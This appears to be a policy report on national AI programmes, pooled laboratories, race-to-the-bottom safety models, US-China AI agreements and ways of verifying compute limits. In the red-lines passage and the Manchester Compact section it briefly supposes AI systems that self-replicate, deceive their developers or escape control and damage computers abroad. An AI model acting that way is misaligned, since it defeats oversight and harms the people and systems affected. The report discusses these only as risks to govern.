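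Naver Cloud, part of South Korea's largest internet company, was eliminated from the country's sovereign AI competition in January 2026. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026) says the company was dropped because it did not meet the "sovereignty" requirement. Naver had reportedly used weights from Alibaba's Qwen for its encoder, the component that turns images into a form the model can process. A start-up, Motif Technologies, later joined the competition.

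The ministry's goal was to reach 95% of the performance of the world's best models. By August, when it judged the second round, the best foreign model scored 63 on the Artificial Analysis index. Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026) gives the Korean scores:

| Developer | Index score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Motif | 47 | Eliminated |
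| Upstage | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | 31 | Advanced |

Motif lost because experts and users together decided 60% of the marks, and it apparently did poorly on usability. That weighting is defensible if the aim is a model that Koreans will use, but odd for an effort to catch up with the frontier.

Motif's score of 47 is still impressive. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which had far more funding, scored 57 a month earlier. A small team in a mid-sized country can therefore get fairly close to China's best models, at least on benchmarks. Motif was much further behind the best American models, with about three quarters of their score.

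The ministry seems to have decided that it was spreading too little money over too many teams. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reported that the ministry was considering concentrating its resources on a single developer. It has since proposed spending 4.7 trillion won ($3.49 billion) on a frontier-level model, according to The Korea Herald. That is about nine times the budget of the first programme, but only about as much as Moonshot raised from investors in July.

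South Korea is also buying far more chips than the competing teams receive from the ministry. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000, about 50,000 for government projects and the rest for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. The ministry's support for the teams was rising from 768 Nvidia B200s to about 1,000, apparently for each team.

### Japan, Britain and Canada

Japan is backing Noetra, a new developer of models for robots and factories. According to Brookings, Noetra has 44 investors, including the bank MUFG, and plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell. Japan's main public AI computer, ABCI 3.0, has 6,128 H200 chips, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026).

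In July 2025, Britain opened Isambard-AI, a £225 million public computer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Britain plans to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030 and has set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that supports British companies. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to Alphabet, an American company.

Canada announced C$2 billion for AI computing in 2024, split between public systems, support for private data centres and help with small companies' computing bills. Cohere, the country's main model developer, made a deal with Germany's Aleph Alpha in 2026. *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) describes the deal as one of several attempts to offer alternatives to American and Chinese systems.

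Brookings expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to make more than $700 billion of capital investments in 2026, an average of $140 billion each. At that rate, one such company would spend each programme's whole budget in the following time:

| Programme | Approximate budget | Time for one American company to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories, public and private | $34 billion | 13 weeks |
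| Japan's support for Rapidus | $19 billion | 7 weeks |
| South Korea's proposed frontier model | $3.5 billion | 9 days |
| Canada's 2024 compute plan | $1.4 billion | 4 days |
| South Korea's model competition | $390 million | 1 day |
| Britain's Isambard-AI | $300 million | 19 hours |

The American companies use much of their equipment to serve customers around the world, so a government that only wanted to train models could manage with less. But most of these budgets also cover several years.

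### Would pooling the effort work?

Many proposals for a joint AI laboratory are modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre. CERN's member states contribute according to national income and share machines that none of them would build alone. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated in 2025 that a "CERN for AI" would need €30–35 billion in its first three years. CERN publishes its results for everyone, but an AI laboratory that published a frontier model would also be helping China and criminals. If the laboratory kept its model secret, it would need rules on who may use it.

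Other proposals are modelled on Airbus, through which European governments pooled money and industrial policy to compete with Boeing. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) called for an international public-private laboratory to train open base models that anyone could build on. Brookings favours sharing only what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing centres and testing, and leaving applications to each country.

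In the most detailed estimate, Leicht, who works on AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, puts the cost of reaching the frontier at roughly $500 billion over four years. More than half would pay for about 3 million Blackwell-class chips and their data centres, which would need 5–6 gigawatts of power. The EU's seven gigafactories would have a fifth as many chips. Leicht admits that the figures could be far off and offers the plan partly as a test of whether governments are serious.

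The EU, Canada and Australia, which Leicht considers the most likely founders, could afford $125 billion a year, which is about half a percent of their combined GDP. Germany alone created a €500 billion infrastructure fund in 2025. But the EU can't change its long-term budget unless all its member states agree, and a new programme of common borrowing would probably be challenged in court.

Governments would also have to move much faster. The Commission announced the gigafactories in February 2025, and the first will take at least three and a half years to open. In that time, the best AI models could go through several generations.

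The members might not stay together either. Washington could offer one country data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving. Leicht doubts that Japan, South Korea or Britain would join, given how much they rely on American security guarantees. He suggests that members commit most of their money in advance so that they can't take it back. Canada shows how hard it is to choose between such a coalition and Washington. At Davos in January 2026, its prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers not to be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyper-scalers", according to Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues (2026). In June he reportedly agreed that the United States could lead a coalition on AI risks, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*.

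Chips may be the hardest obstacle. Three million chips is about half of Nvidia's output for 2026, and the US government could refuse to license the sale. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure chips for the gigafactories, but these companies must still follow American law. Pax Silica, which the EU joined in June 2026, could also become a source of pressure. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter warning that members can't also belong to "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. The letter's immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but its wording could also cover a joint laboratory of American allies. It is unclear whether officials ever sent it.

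A laboratory that aimed to stay several months behind the frontier would be much cheaper. DeepSeek and Moonshot do roughly this with billions or tens of billions of dollars, though distillation has probably helped them. The strongest objection to building one is that Chinese developers already give such models away. Governments would be paying for a version they could trust and that Beijing couldn't discontinue. That may be worth tens of billions of dollars to a large group of countries, but probably not to a single country.

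### Would governments repeat China's mistakes?

Chinese officials chose national champions that mostly didn't build the best models, and Chinese cities copied one another in building data centres until many stood idle. OECD governments could easily do the same. The EU expects its gigafactories to be in at least seven member states, which makes political sense but may not put them where power is cheapest or customers are nearest. South Korea eliminated the developer with its highest benchmark score and may soon back a single team.

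Both programmes differ in part from the Chinese method. The EU pays only for computing time that a site delivers, whereas a Chinese guidance fund invests at the start. South Korea stops supporting the losers on a published timetable, and Motif can still raise private money. These rules should limit waste, but officials can't use them to predict which technology will matter. The danger grows if small budgets lead governments to choose one champion early, because that removes the competition that served China well.

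### Specialising instead

Leicht would rather see allies make themselves useful to the American AI industry, adopt AI well and negotiate secure access than build a rival laboratory. Brookings also advises against trying to match the United States or China at every layer of the AI stack. Governments can specialise in several ways and can combine them.

One strategy is to hold chokepoints in the AI supply chain. ASML's machines and South Korean memory matter as much to American AI companies as to Chinese ones. Supporters want governments to protect and expand such positions so that Washington has something to lose if it cuts allies off. But the threat is hard to use. If the Netherlands withheld machines from American chipmakers, it would hurt its own largest technology company and invite retaliation, and ASML needs American parts. Brookings recommends treating these positions as a reason for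 mutual restraint and never as a weapon.

**Leading in adoption.** Ding's theory of diffusion favours this strategy. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026), published on WiredGov by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, similarly argues that models close to the best are good enough for most work in factories, hospitals and shipping. This is also the cheapest strategy for governments, because companies pay for most of it. But a country that puts American AI into every hospital has more to lose from another order like the one in June. Governments can reduce that risk by requiring, when they buy AI for important services, that those services be able to switch models.

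**Industrial AI.** Japanese, German and South Korean manufacturers have decades of data from machines and production lines. Competing companies could use federated learning to train a shared model without handing over that data. Each factory trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the parameter changes to a central server, which combines them. This is the main hope behind Noetra. China is a strong competitor, with about 4.5 times as many industrial robots in operation as Japan. Brookings therefore suggests concentrating on power grids, railways, hospitals and defence, where buyers may reject a Chinese controller at any price. That market is smaller, and governments would have to commit to buying from one another to make it worthwhile.

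**Assurance.** Britain's AI Security Institute has become one of the main testers of American and Chinese models. Testing costs far less than training and gives a government early warning of new dangers. However, testers can examine unreleased American models only if the developers or the US government let them, so this expertise gives a government influence but little independence.

Crawford and colleagues reported that Canada, the EU and Japan were among the governments that asked for access to Mythos after its limited release in April 2026. An agreement to guarantee access could require several months' notice before any cut-off and continued service for hospitals and utilities. It could also place a copy of the model in a secure data centre on allied territory. In return, allies could offer electricity, data centre sites and a large market. American developers have their own reasons to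 like such deals, and OpenAI (2025) has urged South Korea to combine domestic AI with partnerships like OpenAI's.

A contract with a company would not have prevented the June shutdown, because Anthropic had to obey the order. A promise of continued access would have to come from the US government, and a later president could still break it. A government with its own chips and a tested open model could negotiate better, since it could turn down a bad agreement and would still have a model to run if a good one failed.

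## Would agreement with China serve OECD states better than a race?

OECD states would probably gain from narrow agreements with China on AI incidents, nuclear weapons and terrorist misuse, because China wants such agreements too and nobody would have to give up a lead. Limits on how powerful AI may become could reduce the danger much more, but neither China nor the United States could yet check whether the other was complying.

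### How can a race make AI less safe?

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which precautions slow a team down. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its project succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's project succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

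Suppose there are two teams that know each other's strength, and the leader is ahead by Δ. Once the leader has chosen s, the follower has two options:

- **Concede.** The leader succeeds with probability s, so the follower can expect s(1 − e).
- **Overtake.** The follower makes up the difference by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then wins and can expect about s − Δ.

A rival gains by overtaking the leader if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. If the leader chooses more safety than Δ/e, it will therefore lose the race to a less careful rival. The leader can be completely safe if Δ is at least as large as e, so s = min(1, Δ/e).

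With Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader can set its safety level as high as s = 0.4. The follower then expects 0.2 whether it concedes (0.4 × 0.5) or overtakes (0.4 − 0.2). With e = 1, the follower gets nothing by conceding, so the leader has to cut its safety to 0.2.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
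| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

Starting from the second row, doubling the lead helps as much as halving the enmity. In the model, then, export controls can help by widening the lead, and détente by reducing enmity. But if controls double both the lead and the enmity, the result is the last row, which is no safer than the second. China restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American controls, which suggests that controls can increase enmity.

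Armstrong and his co-authors also found that knowing more can make a race more dangerous. Suppose e is 0.5 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.5. By their formulas, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows either team's capability, and averages 67% if both teams know both. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a strong reason to take fewer precautions. This is a problem for agreements that rely on openness about capabilities, but the model doesn't cover what happens if teams can see each other's precautions.

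### How far can the model guide policy?

The model's numbers have no units, so nobody can say whether a lead of four to eight months is a Δ of 0.1 or 0.9, or measure how much Beijing would mind an American success. The model also assumes a single finish line and one winner, whereas Chinese developers have repeatedly matched American advances within months. Its teams choose their level of safety once and cannot bargain, monitor each other or punish cheating, so the model can't show whether an agreement would last.

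*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the race model assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. If a disaster mostly hurt the country that caused it, the follower would lose less by conceding, and the leader could take more safety precautions. A windfall clause is a promise by AI developers to share any enormous profits. It would lower e in the model, because the loser would get part of the prize. But this would work only if China believed that an American company and the US government would keep the promise after winning.

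Other models give different results. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race no matter how large the shared disaster would be. Countries might do the same, partly because a country that holds back still suffers if its rival causes the disaster. But Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. These results are compatible in principle, because a country may gain little by stopping alone but a lot from a pause that also binds its rival.

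### Does talk of a race help to create one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argued that describing AI development as a race makes governments feel insecure and cooperation look naive, even if no race is under way. They also argued that a real race would tempt developers to neglect safety and could give the winner dangerous power. They preferred to describe AI as a shared problem and opportunity.

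Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that the popular picture of America and China racing to superintelligence was inaccurate and could become self-fulfilling. There is a precedent in the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and a large Soviet build-up followed.

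The evidence from 2026 partly supports Ó hÉigeartaigh. China's plans put adoption first, and its government turned away Nvidia's H200 chips, which it would surely not have done if it were racing to reach superintelligence in the next year or two. But DeepSeek still puts smarter models ahead of revenue, so China's companies seem to be racing harder than its government.

The usual reply is that restraint by one side gives the other the lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) divides the pro-racing view into two priorities, avoiding rules that slow a country's own developers and slowing its competitors. The view also assumes that someone else is racing or soon will be. The race model gives the reply some support. With Δ = 0.2 and e = 1, a leader that insists on a safety level of 0.4 loses to a follower with a safety level just under 0.2, so the leader's caution gains nothing.

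However, this argument only rules out delays longer than the lead. If American developers are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, they could all take an extra month to test each model and still be ahead. One company can't easily do this alone, because its closest rivals are other American companies. The US government could require all of them to do it without China's agreement.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing is against a country's own interest, because it raises the risk of catastrophe for that country and because it is doubtful that the winner could dominate the others. The doubt about dominance fits the slow pace of military adoption, but is less convincing for cyber operations.

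### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little more seems to have happened until Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026.

During that visit the two governments agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "Super Intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for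 it.

A near miss involving AI may have helped the talks. According to a CNN story from 18 September, retold in a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, American special forces analysts used a chatbot in the spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot falsely reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and had the operation called off. The Pentagon declined to comment. Negotiators met two days after the story came out, but neither government has linked the two events.

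In November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. That is broader than the 2024 nuclear agreement, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives only Bessent's account. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

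Requiring human involvement is also a weak standard. If the cargo ship story is accurate, humans were involved throughout, and most of them believed the chatbot. A useful rule would also require someone to check the evidence independently before acting on it.

The incident channel is also vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The Chinese side wanted the November talks to settle such questions, including a shared definition of "major risk", deadlines for reporting and consequences for failing to report, according to a blog linked to China's state broadcaster and cited in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. No public document shows that the talks settled any of this.

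Bessent had expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, but *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump was reluctant in September to introduce guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead. The law scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, thinks the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would be a bigger step than an incident channel, which provides a warning only after something has gone wrong.

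The talks have continued so far, even though American agencies accused six Chinese developers of distillation in September and the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. According to 虎嗅网, the US trade representative had kept chip controls off the agenda. Separating chip controls from safety makes narrow agreements easier, but it also means China gets no relief from the controls in return for cooperating on safety.

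### What does China propose, and should others believe it?

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, on the day that Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China wants to base in Shanghai. The 13-point plan covers shared infrastructure, open-source software, data, technical standards and help for developing countries, with the United Nations as the main forum. On safety, it calls for testing systems, grading risks, sharing information about threats and planning for emergencies. It does not provide for inspections or limit what anyone may build.

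Xi told Trump at the White House in September that the two countries should play to their strengths rather than guard against each other, according to a Xinhua report republished by Yicai. Xi also called for joint efforts against misuse of AI and for humans to keep control of the technology. "Guard against each other" presumably refers to export controls, so Xi was complaining about those controls as well as offering to cooperate.

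Several prominent Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, joined Western researchers in Beijing in March 2024 to propose "red lines" for AI. They proposed that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers. They also called for a way to verify that countries were respecting these limits.

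There are good reasons to doubt how much this binds anyone:

- Scientists can advise the Communist Party but can't commit it to anything, and China has no independent press or courts to expose a broken promise.
- China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that almost no real weapon would count. In September 2024 it declined to endorse an international text on military AI that included human control of nuclear weapons, two months before it agreed to the same principle with Biden.
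- Chinese developers have published much less about safety than the leading American ones. The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, gave DeepSeek and Z.ai failing grades in July 2025, though no American company scored above C+.
- A Shanghai-based organisation would give China influence over standards and over the developing countries that it wants as customers.

China may still be sincere about safety. The Communist Party wants to control everything important in China, so it has its own reasons to fear an AI that nobody controls. Its doubts about the United States are also reasonable, since the US government pressed for cooperation on AI incidents while tightening chip controls. OECD states don't need to know what Chinese leaders believe if they can choose agreements that each side has a reason to keep.

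### What can the UN and Britain add?

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists, similar to the UN's climate panel, to assess the evidence on AI, and a yearly dialogue between governments. Neither can inspect a data centre or order anyone to stop developing AI. China supports both, but the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. The panel could still help to settle what counts as a serious risk, which the American and Chinese governments have left open.

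Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group that includes China and the United States, to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
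3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI serves science and medicine, and bad actors can't get it.

These are aims rather than rules. The third would add the most to what China and the United States have agreed, because it would involve outsiders. Burnham has offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which was due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

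Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. That will be a hard role for a close American ally that has signed Pax Silica. The obstacles include American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable, according to Enikos (2026), a Greek news site summarising Politico. Britain also has no general AI law to offer as an example, because it is putting international agreement first (Business Quarter, 2026, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*).

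The Compact could still be useful if it gives other OECD states a part in arrangements that the United States and China are now making alone. A model that escapes its developer's control in California or Hangzhou could damage computers in Germany within minutes, but Germany is not part of the American-Chinese incident channel.

### Which agreements could anyone check?

| Agreement | What each side would have to check | Feasible now? |
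|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on nuclear use | Software inside secret command systems | Checking is not, but neither side has much reason to cheat |
| Incident reporting | Whether the other side hid a serious incident | Mostly, once they define an incident |
| Preventing terrorist misuse | Whether released models give dangerous help | Largely, by testing the models |
| Limits on development | Where the chips are and what they compute | Only in part |

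No government will let a rival inspect the software that controls its nuclear weapons. But a government would gain little by letting a machine launch them, since a false alarm could lead to its own country's destruction. AI that advises the people who decide whether to launch is a harder problem, because a president with six minutes to act may simply accept a computer's assessment, and no agreement between leaders would reveal that this had happened.

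**Incident reporting.** States could agree to report AI incidents to one another, as they did for nuclear accidents. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, they adopted a convention that requires them to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. AI incidents would often be difficult to hide, because victims, security companies and the developer's own staff may talk, but an incident that stays inside a laboratory is much easier to hide. Reporting also requires governments to respond when contacted. After an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, even though the two armed forces had a hotline.

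An agreement to prevent terrorist misuse would be the easiest to check, because anyone can download an open-weight model and see whether it helps with dangerous requests. Testers can also question closed models that developers offer to the public. The two governments would have to agree on which abilities are too dangerous to publish, since nobody can recall open weights. Biological weapons are a better place to start than cyberattacks, because neither government wants terrorists to make a virus, while both want tools for hacking each other.

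### Could governments verify limits on development?

A limit on development might cap the compute anyone may use to train a model, or forbid AI systems from improving themselves without supervision. An inspector would first have to find the chips. Very large sites are easy to see, since a hundred thousand Nvidia B200s need about 200 megawatts and satellites can photograph the buildings and cooling equipment. But DeepSeek trained V3 on only 2,048 chips, which would need roughly 3 megawatts and fit in an ordinary industrial building. Chipmakers' sales records would help to count the chips, though not those that Huawei makes or that smugglers bring in.

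The inspector would then have to find out what the chips were doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method:

1. During training, each chip occasionally records a short fingerprint of the model's parameters.
2. The developer keeps a full log of the training data, the settings and the parameters at each stage.
3. An inspector picks some stages at random and repeats the calculations.
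4. If the results don't match the next recorded fingerprint, the developer's log is false.

If 5% of the stages in a log are false, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of catching at least one. But these checks work only for chips that the inspector knows about, and only if nobody has tampered with the chips' recording system. The inspector also needs access to the model and its training data, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. The two countries could build a secure inspection site that both trust, but designing one would take years of technical work and negotiation.

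A fixed cap on training compute would weaken as methods improve. If developers need two thirds less compute each year for the same result, then in two years a cap set today would allow models that now require nine times the cap. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap and find a way to cover AI research done by running existing models, which a cap on training would miss.

An agreement without verification could leave the more honest side worse off. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. China accepts international inspectors at its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it doesn't refuse inspection on principle.

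China has refused to join nuclear arms limits with the United States and Russia on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller, and it could make the same objection about AI. A cap that preserved today's shares would leave China with about a seventh of America's compute, while an equal cap would require the United States to give up most of its advantage. Neither country is likely to accept the other's preferred cap unless it comes to fear AI more than it fears its rival.
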